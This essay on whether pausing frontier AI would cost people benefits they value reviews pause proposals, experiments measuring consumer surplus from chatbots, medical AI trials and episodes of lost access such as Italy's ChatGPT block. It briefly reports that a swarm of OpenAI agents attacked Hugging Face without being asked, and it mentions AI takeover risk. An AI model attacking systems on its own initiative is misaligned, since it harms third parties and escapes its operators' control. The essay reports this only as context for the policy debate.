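# Whether pausing AI would take away benefits people value, and who may impose costs on others

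## The objection and what a pause would stop

A pause on artificial intelligence is a deliberate halt or slowing of work on AI systems more capable than existing ones. One company can adopt a pause, a state can legislate one, or several states can agree on one by treaty. Most calls for a pause concern frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable yet built and that power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who want a pause fear that a few companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, before anyone knows how to control it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%.

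In its strongest form, the objection is that a pause would impose a nearly certain loss on many people who never agreed to it, in order to reduce a risk whose size nobody can measure. These people might include a student who uses a chatbot as a tutor because her parents cannot pay for a human one, or a man with a slow cancer who is waiting for a drug that does not exist yet. Neither has a view on superintelligence. For some, the loss would be permanent, since a cure that comes three years late does not help a patient who has died in the meantime. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a personal version of the objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that not building the technology "deprives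 humanity of benefits", though he also thinks that building it too fast is reckless.

Supporters of a pause concede part of this. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to stop superintelligence, admit that their plan "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay in favour of restraint, grants that the trade-offs are real and could be reason enough to reject some ways of slowing down.

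They reply that the student and the patient never agreed to the danger either, and that if delaying a stranger's medicine needs a justification, so does exposing that stranger to a chance of death. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, and that perhaps one to ten individuals would control a superintelligence built under present conditions. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders objected to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" making decisions for everybody else.

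The exchange combines two questions. The first, which is mostly factual, is whether people would lose something they value, and how much. The second, which is moral and political, is who may impose a delay or a danger on others. Answering one does not settle the other. A quarantine can be right even though it takes a great deal from healthy people, and a group with no authority might overstep by halting a project that nobody would miss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies the question of authority to Amodei himself. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

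Even the factual question of whether people would lose anything in a pause depends on the *baseline*, the state of affairs from which a loss is measured. Suppose a bus line ends a mile short of a village, and the council cancels an extension it had promised for next spring. The villagers have lost nothing compared with the service they have today, but they have lost something compared with the service they were about to get, and anyone who took a job in town because of the promise will certainly think so. Much of the disagreement over pausing AI comes from people using different baselines. Compared with today, a pause that leaves current products alone takes nothing away, while further development adds a danger. Compared with the future people would have had if development had continued, the pause takes away every gain they could have expected, and the added safety counts as an extra benefit.

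The benefits therefore fall into three classes. *Existing tools* are the chatbots, coding assistants, translators and scan readers that people use now. Withdrawing one is a loss on either baseline, and economists have run experiments to measure the loss. *Near-term improvements* are the better versions that users would get over the next few years without a pause. *Hoped-for transformations* are the largest potential benefits, such as cures for ageing or for most diseases. They are the least certain of the three, and they account for the highest estimates in models of lives lost through delay.

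### What each proposal would forbid

None of the six main proposals orders companies to switch off the models people use today. Two of them, a draft treaty and a US Senate bill, contain powers that could have that effect.

The best-known early call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. GPT-4 would have stayed on sale, and the signatories wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. No leading laboratory stopped. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would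 have had little to study in the extra time.

Amodei's own plan, from September 2026, is the mildest of the six. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He calls his plan pacing the frontier. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would then try to bring in authoritarian states. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he hopes to gain an extra year or two. Users would keep everything they have but wait longer for some improvements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later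 proposed legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself, in the same month that Anthropic delayed its own next training run. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His slowdown counts as a pause under the broad definition, though he would reject the label.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not a general slowdown in AI development. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. A paragraph of context distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools, which "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The prohibition would not remove any existing model. But the statement sets no threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether next year's chatbot would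 count as a tool or a step towards superintelligence. The effect on near-term improvements would depend on whoever wrote the rules. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, calls for targeted regulation of the most powerful models and room for beneficial applications to flourish, but he does not say where the line falls either.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez targeted computing capacity instead. Their March 2026 bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, the buildings full of chips that train and run the models, until Congress passes AI legislation that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the text in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The conditions for ending the moratorium are broad, covering AI safety,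 the sharing of AI's economic gains with workers, and electricity prices, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Ocasio-Cortez's office.

Existing data centers and tools would keep running under this bill, and companies could even train new models on the chips they already own. But users would face scarcity, because a growing number of customers would compete with new training runs for a nearly fixed stock of machines. The bill also covers much more than frontier models. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 4214*, a site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it for AI at scale, or if it exceeds 20 megawatts and has either very power-dense racks or liquid cooling. Because that definition is based on scale and equipment, it would cover a large cluster for drug discovery as readily as one for chatbots.

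Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a far more thorough halt. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, have a version that is similar in most respects and puts the United States and China in charge.

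Both drafts limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. States would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require international supervision, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted amount, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions an estimate that about 30 models had passed ten times the limit by 2025. Improvements that come from larger training runs would therefore stop, potentially for decades.

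Better training methods would reduce this effect a little. According to Scher and colleagues, such methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's number each year. At that rate a fourfold gap closes in roughly fifteen months, so a developer could by now train something like R1 under the ceiling. But the treaty would freeze this progress too, from the day it took effect, because it restricts research into better training methods.

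Existing tools would, in principle, remain available. Scher and colleagues intend to preserve access to current AI, and the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft exempts prompting and other techniques that do not change a trained model from its limits on research into frontier methods. But the enforcement articles could still disrupt access. States would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Inspectors could cap the speed of the chips and of the connections between them to ensure that a data center is serving users, not training a new model. If inspectors could not get enough assurance, the hardware "must be powered off", along with any chatbot running on it. The draft also restricts research that would make AI cheaper to run, so services that survived would probably stay expensive for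 longer.

Sanders's demand comes closest to affecting the models now in use. He cited the attack on Hugging Face on September 3, 2026, when he called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, as reported in Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose description of the attack Sanders had quoted, answered that pausing now would raise the risk of an AI takeover. He would support a pause with a clear purpose, such as making sure that the systems about to speed up AI research are well monitored and reliably act in people's interests.

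The ban's reach depends on how superintelligence is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's frontier models arguably meet that test, and under the summary a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence. The sponsors used a narrower definition when they introduced the bill on September 23. In their announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across most domains. Current models are less likely to meet that definition, though perhaps not for long, given that Amodei describes AI as surpassing people "in domain after domain".

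Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But the new department could order dangerous systems taken offline, modified or disabled. Representative Greg Casar, the co-sponsor, says the bill would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI. Frontier models already do some of that work, so a regulator who read the provision broadly could order changes to products now on sale. New models would need federal approval before release, which would delay them for an unknown length of time.

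### Which benefits need frontier models

A pause on frontier models takes away less if the benefits people care about come from other systems. The main alternative is narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as reading scans or predicting the shapes of proteins. Existing tools include both narrow systems and general chatbots. A general chatbot needs a model that is at the frontier, or was when it was trained, but it does not need a new one. Most near-term improvements to chatbots depend on new training, although companies can get somewhat more out of an old model with better prompts and better software around it.

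The disagreement is about the hoped-for transformations. Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, argues that narrow systems could supply much of the medical gain, so patients would lose far less from a halt at the frontier than the objection implies. The treaty drafters evidently hope so too. MIRI's version explicitly permits medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and its supervising body could authorize specialized training runs for medical purposes. Whether narrow systems would be enough depends largely on what limits medical research. They can work through a series of well-defined prediction problems one at a time. But if research is limited by the judgement needed to decide which problem to attack, read across several fields and plan the next experiment, a general system might do something that no collection of narrow ones can, which is closer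 to what Amodei expects from AI.

Critics of a pause reply that a broad slowdown would restrict medical tools even if that wasn't the intention. The drafts partly support this objection. Under the Yudkowsky and Soares draft, a medical model above the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations needs a two-thirds vote of an international council. One between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs a review that the agency can extend without limit, unless the council has voted to exempt it. Medical AI also runs on the same chips as other AI, and both drafts restrict research into faster ones. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage outside AI but expect the restrictions to be "somewhat broad within AI", which includes medical AI.

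The critics also worry that people alarmed by superintelligence may stop distinguishing it from the software in a radiology department, and that hospitals and funders may become cautious too. This is harder to check. In a comment below Hunt's article, one reader agreed with him that there must be a moratorium on "all future AI features", which Hunt had not proposed. One comment proves very little, but it is an example of the confusion the critics have in mind.

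Some people doubt that near-term improvements matter as much as either side assumes, because societies could spend decades absorbing the AI that already exists. Hospitals, courts and schools change slowly, and much of the value in today's models may lie in uses nobody has worked out yet. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives safety as a major reason for slow adoption in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Its example is a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results depended partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

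If cases like this are typical, the need for careful testing delays better care at least as much as a shortage of capable models does, and testing could continue during a pause. However, some existing models go unused because they are unreliable, and a more capable successor may be the quickest way to fix that. The sepsis predictor was also a narrow tool, so its failure is a reason to doubt that narrow AI will deliver medical gains quickly.

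## Experiments on how much users value AI tools

The benefits people already get from AI are easier to measure than the others a pause might affect. Prices are a poor measure of these benefits, because most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, and someone who gets a tool free may still be much worse off without it. Economists therefore try to measure *consumer surplus*, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

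One way to do this is to offer people money to stop using the product. The smallest payment a person would take is her *willingness to accept*. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 to her. If she gives it up, she loses $50 of value but saves the $20 fee, so any payment above $30 leaves her better off. Her willingness to accept is therefore $30, which equals her consumer surplus. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the value of AI to American users, relies on this equivalence.

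Economists could instead ask how much people would pay to get the product, which usually gives a lower figure. The right question depends on whether people already have access. Paying people to give up a product therefore suits existing chatbots better than next year's model, which nobody has yet.

### From a yes-or-no offer to $172 billion

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users of generative AI, which produces text, images or video, how much they value it. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but excluded anyone who had never used the tools.

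Each person said whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a single sum of money. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. One answer is little evidence of how much a person values the tools, since someone who refuses $50 might have wanted $51 or $5,000. But around 270 people saw each amount in 2026, so the shares who refused give seven points on a demand curve.

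The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to the answers. They modeled the probability that a user accepts an offer of *p* dollars as Λ(α + β ln *p*), where Λ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The number α determines what share of users would accept $1, and β determines how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. Half of users accept when α + β ln *p* equals zero, so the median willingness to accept is exp(−α/β) dollars.

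Adding up the share of users who refuse at each price gives the mean amount they want, which is the area under the demand curve. This works because a user who wants $80 would refuse every offer below $80, so she is counted in the share at each of those prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stopped adding at $500, their highest offer, which in effect treated anyone who would hold out for more as wanting exactly $500.

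| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve months, and it leaves out everyone over 64. Even so, it is about twelve times the $14.2 billion that the researchers cite as worldwide consumer revenue from these products in 2025. Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier put the 2024 total at $97 billion, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The typical user valued these tools much less then, with a median of 52 cents in a smaller survey in December 2024.

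The 2026 mean is almost eleven times the median, so a minority of users account for most of the value. The paper does not work out the rest of the curve, but the two published figures are enough to do so, and they imply a β of about 0.41. On that curve, about 27% of users would give up AI for a month in return for $1, and about 29% would refuse $100. Roughly $85 of the $124.50 mean comes from the part of the curve between $100 and $500.

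The $172 billion total therefore depends heavily on the $500 cap, which is reasonable but arbitrary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative because 12% of respondents refused even that much. But with β this low, the area under the curve grows without limit as the cap rises, and a $1,000 cap would have produced a mean of about $200. The curve may also overstate the mean, since it implies that about 18% of users would refuse $500, when only 12% did. The median doesn't depend on the cap, so it is a better guide to what an ordinary user would lose.

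How often people use AI tools best predicts how much they value them. With other characteristics held constant, regular users' median valuation is about $37 a month higher than infrequent users'. People who use AI at work value the tools about $9 more than those who don't, and men value them about $9 more than women. Asian users value them about $19 more than white users, and older people value them somewhat more than younger people. People who use AI for technical help, practical guidance or looking things up also value it more, but using it for writing makes no clear difference.

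Having a college degree makes no clear difference either, and income is only weakly related to how much people value the tools, so the value is not confined to well-off professionals. Dollar figures may still understate what poorer users would lose. A student who is short of money might accept $20 to go a month without the AI tool that is her only tutor, while a richer student might refuse $200 to give it up even though he needs it much less.

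### What better models added

The $172 billion figure measures what users would lose without any chatbots, but none of the main pause proposals is meant to take chatbots away. The change between the two surveys is more informative about a pause on new models, because development continued during the eight months between them.

The Stanford lab's web page describes a way to divide such a change into three parts. The paper does not include the division, so the amounts below are a separate calculation from its figures. They split the $56 billion rise as follows:

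- Higher value per user: 98.78 million original users × $26.50 more per month × 12 = about $31 billion.
- More users: 16.55 million new users × the original $98 per month × 12 = about $19 billion.
- Interaction, meaning the extra $26.50 on each of the new users: 16.55 million × $26.50 × 12 = about $5 billion.

A pause on new models need not stop adoption. In July 2025 about half of American adults under 65 did not use generative AI, and they could have started with existing models. The $31 billion is therefore a rough upper limit on the value that the period's better models added for people already using AI. The true amount is probably lower, because value per user can rise even if the models stay the same, as people discover new uses and employers build the tools into daily work.

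The ceiling is rough for two reasons. If newcomers value AI less than early adopters do, they lower the average, which then understates how much the early adopters gained. Better models also presumably attract some of the newcomers, in which case a pause would have prevented part of the other $25 billion as well.

The $31 billion is also a yearly rate that users reached only at the end of the period. If value per user rose steadily, the original users gained only about $10 billion during the eight months. At a steady rate of improvement, though, a pause twice as long would cause about four times the loss, because the gap between the models people had and the ones they would have had would widen every month.

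It is doubtful that improvement continues at a steady rate. By July 2026 the total had risen to $183 billion, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the whole increase came from growth in the number of users. Taken literally, these figures mean that four more months of AI development added nothing for the average user. A more cautious reading is that surveys of this size may be too noisy to detect a few months of progress, or that lighter users may have joined and lowered the average.

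Another limit of these experiments is that nobody had to give anything up, and people may name different sums when the money is real. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) compared the method with real payments for giving up Facebook and found that the results broadly agreed. The 2026 paper lists a similar check for AI as future work. Evidence of what people do when they lose an AI tool is separate from these experiments. People who take online surveys may also be keener on technology than most, although limiting the survey to AI users reduces this problem.

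The surveys cover only the United States and only one month. The researchers think people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to go without AI for a year. Somebody can postpone a project for a month, but not for the length of a degree. On the other hand, a year gives people time to find substitutes.

The total leaves out the companies' profits and any effect on third parties, good or bad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention digital addiction, the loss of expertise and changes in the rate of scientific discovery. The total also leaves out hoped-for cures, because a man deciding whether to go without ChatGPT until next month has no reason to count a drug that AI might help discover for him in five years.

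### When everyone gives up a product together

In the Stanford surveys, each person imagines losing AI while everyone else keeps it, but a ban would apply to everyone at once. The difference is large for some products. People may use a product partly to avoid being left out or left behind, and that part of its value would disappear if nobody had it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this effect for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). In 2023 they asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because a computer would draw a random payment and their answers determined whether they would deactivate their accounts for that amount.

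The students first named a price for quitting alone, which averaged $55 for TikTok users and $47 for Instagram users. The averages fell to $39 and $37 when the researchers had also offered to pay the other participating students at their university to quit. Finally, the students chose between leaving things as they were and having all participating students, themselves included, deactivate together. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for everyone to quit, and Instagram users would pay $6. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

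The students' answers are consistent once the cost of being left out enters the sum. Let *u*(0, *X*) be how well off a person is without the product when a share *X* of other people use it. The usual measure of consumer surplus compares using the product with being the only one to quit. To find out whether people are better off because the product exists, the comparison should be with a world in which nobody uses it. The two measures differ by exactly *u*(0, *X*):

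value of keeping it while others do = value of its existing at all − *u*(0, *X*)

On average, students valued their own access to TikTok at $55 when others kept theirs, but valued the product's existence at −$24. This puts *u*(0, *X*) at −$79, meaning that being the one student without TikTok was $79 worse than a month in which nobody had it. Users who pay to keep a product they wish did not exist are in what the researchers call a product market trap. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that TikTok's average value falls to −$43 when non-users, who valued it even less, are included.

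The study has weaknesses. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined probably liked the platforms more. The mass deactivation also never happened, because the researchers needed two thirds of the students at a university and did not get that many at any of them. On average, Instagram users had thought there was a 45% chance it would go ahead. But the result does not seem to come from a general dislike of technology, because students in the same experiment put a clearly positive value on the existence of navigation apps, which are just as useful to someone when nobody else has them.

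Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, come closest to repeating this experiment with AI. They asked about 2,000 parents of teenagers, mostly in the United States, how much they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription for their child's education. The subscription normally cost $60, and some families actually received one. Parents offered over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than when 20% did.

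The researchers also told some parents about a field experiment in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI scored nearly 20% lower on a later test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's skills, yet offered almost exactly as much for the subscription. However, 57% of them would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had heard only about the benefits. Parents who wanted a ban most often said they let their own child use AI because children without it would fall behind.

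This is good evidence that some demand for AI in schools comes from fear of falling behind others. It does not show that parents, let alone users in general, are worse off because chatbots exist. The question about a ban was yes or no, with no money at stake, and most parents who had not heard about the risk did not want a ban. Schoolwork is also unusually competitive. Nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of adults, with real money at stake, what price they would put on everyone giving up chatbots together.

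Chatbots probably fall somewhere between TikTok and a navigation app. In the Stanford survey, 83% of users looked up information with AI, and an answer about a recipe or a tax form is just as useful when other people use AI too. But applicants who polish every job application letter with AI because their competitors do would lose much less if everyone stopped than if only they stopped. The $172 billion figure therefore probably overstates what users would collectively lose, though nobody has measured by how much.

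The fear of falling behind matters less still if a pause leaves existing tools in place, because everyone would be using the same generation of models. The only evidence on slower upgrades comes from phones. In a survey of 500 Americans by Bursztyn and colleagues, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The comparison with AI is loose because a new phone costs hundreds of dollars, while a better chatbot often arrives in the same app at no extra charge.

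### Whether the benefits are real

People sometimes pay for things that don't help them. Randomised trials can test whether a tool helps by giving it to some people and not to others, then comparing how the two groups perform.

AI tools appear to improve performance at work, and the gains can be largest for people with less education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a realistic business problem, with payment for good work, and gave some of them an AI assistant. The assistant improved performance at every level of education, but by much more among the less educated. When all the participants then did another exercise without AI, their results still varied with education. The assistant had narrowed the gap in what people could produce with it but had not removed the underlying difference in skill,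 so less educated people would have the most to lose if a pause disrupted access.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) describes a trial in which people studied a technical subject on their own, using either a chatbot or traditional materials. The chatbot improved the average result, but some users gained little or did worse. Skill in getting useful answers out of the model and checking them, rather than grades or prior knowledge, predicted who would benefit. People can learn that skill on existing models, which is one way value per user could keep rising during a pause.

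Evidence from the home is weaker and harder to interpret. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) estimates the effect of adopting ChatGPT from American households' browsing records rather than from an experiment. Adopters spent more time on leisure browsing and no less on productive tasks. If ChatGPT helped them get more done in the same time, the extra output and the extra leisure are both benefits that economic statistics would miss. But if they spent the extra leisure on sites like TikTok, the students in the social media experiment might not consider it a benefit.

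In medicine, the best evidence of benefit comes from tools that a pause on frontier models would probably not affect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, finds the strongest evidence in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI flags suspicious areas in images. The largest screening trial, MASAI, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

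Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore looks at interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, and it did. Together with the saving in radiologists' time, this is a solid benefit of narrow AI.

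A general language model had less effect in a trial in Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI advice built into the medical record. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the AI, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The AI cost four cents per patient, and the officers who had it wrote better notes, recorded more appropriate diagnoses and chose more appropriate treatment plans.

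Model quality does not seem to have been the main obstacle. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious type of alert, and rated 92% of the AI's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of those cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified 72% of the time. Clinics could try to improve how officers use the advice through training and better software around the same model, which a pause on new models would not prevent.

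## What happened when people lost access to AI

The Americans in the Stanford surveys never had to go without AI, but other people have. Italians lost ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, users elsewhere have lost AI tools for a few hours during outages, and OpenAI has withdrawn a model that some of its customers loved. People's behavior in these episodes is a check on what they say the tools are worth.

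### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy the same day and restored it on April 28, after adding an age check and letting people object to the use of their data for training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the decision came without warning and was unrelated to ChatGPT's economic effects. Researchers could therefore compare Italians with similar people in nearby countries who still had access.

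Programmers were the easiest group to study, because many work in public on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's block on ChatGPT, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile became about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software, but they then recovered. The absolute drop was small, since only about 2.4% of these users released anything on a given day. Their total activity did not clearly change.

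A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper with an analysis of more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no clear overall change in the amount or quality of Italians' output over the first four working days of the block, although Italians were about a third less likely to close an "issue", meaning a reported bug or request. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in early 2023, so before the block novices may have lost time on mistakes they couldn't spot. It may also just have distracted them. The paper's measure of experience is crude, based only on whether someone opened a GitHub account before 2017.

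*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found the opposite. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut Italian developers' output by 6.4% and their uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices' output fell the most. When the service returned, code reviews and discussions rose by 9.6%.

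The different time spans may explain much of the disagreement. Without ChatGPT, a novice could do better for two days by avoiding its mistakes but worse over a month for lack of its explanations. Kreitmeir and Raschky did see the novices' gains shrink after the second day. The four-week result is more useful for judging a longer loss of access. It averages over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so if a third of them had been using it, for example, the loss per user would be about 19%. However, the researchers counted contributions to public projects and did not measure how much those contributions were worth.

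Italians could also still get some help from AI during the block. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the block, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor, so people probably used them mostly at home. They think the workarounds make the measured effects too small, while Bonabi and colleagues think workarounds made little difference to their own results. People who take the trouble to get round a block evidently want the blocked service, which fits the surveys' finding that a minority of users value AI very highly.

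Investors reacted more strongly than programmers did. Bertomeu and colleagues compared listed Italian firms with European firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries. Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could do or assist lost about 9% of their value during Italy's block of ChatGPT, relative to less exposed firms. Small and new firms lost more. Financial analysts based in Italy also published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

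Four weeks of lost work cannot account for a 9% fall in the exposed firms' share prices. A company worth fifteen times its annual profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Investors were probably worried about further restrictions, and the share prices had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT came back. But the Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block may have protected large established companies from smaller rivals, in which case some of the lost value moved from one group of firms to another. They also warn that nobody can measure the effect on a whole market precisely.

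Bertomeu objected both to what the ChatGPT ban had cost and to how the regulator had imposed it. In Savat (2023), *A cautionary tale*, he complains that the regulator acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials". The regulator could have answered that OpenAI had not consulted the people whose data it collected. The dispute about pausing AI is similar, but it is larger and concerns survival rather than privacy.

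### When the service goes down

Outages are shorter than the Italian block but much more common. In *AIDA*, Wenbin Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 disruptions at 30 AI providers and compared it with public records of automated cryptocurrency trading. The trading records show when traders release new programs and when their existing programs make trades.

On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing new programs on the Ethereum network fell by about a third. It was down by a similar amount two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running mostly traded as usual. The exception was forced sales of borrowers' collateral, an uncommon type of trade, which were rarer during outages for reasons Wu could not establish.

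The cryptocurrency bot illustrates the difference between using AI to build something and using the finished product, though few people outside the trade would miss such a bot. A water pump designed with AI still works when the AI doesn't. People can also keep some of what they learn from AI. Wenbin Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the agents kept up their faster pace, apparently because they had learned its methods.

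Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users to go without chatbots and similar tools for four days and keep diaries. Participants found gaps in the tasks they had been handing to AI, and their work suffered. But working unaided also brought back some professional values they felt they had let slip. They also noticed how normal AI use had become around them. A four-day study of ten people cannot show how common these reactions are. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit posts about a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes a similar mix of practical reliance and emotional attachment.

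### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users' attachment to AI models became a public issue in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o with almost no notice. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

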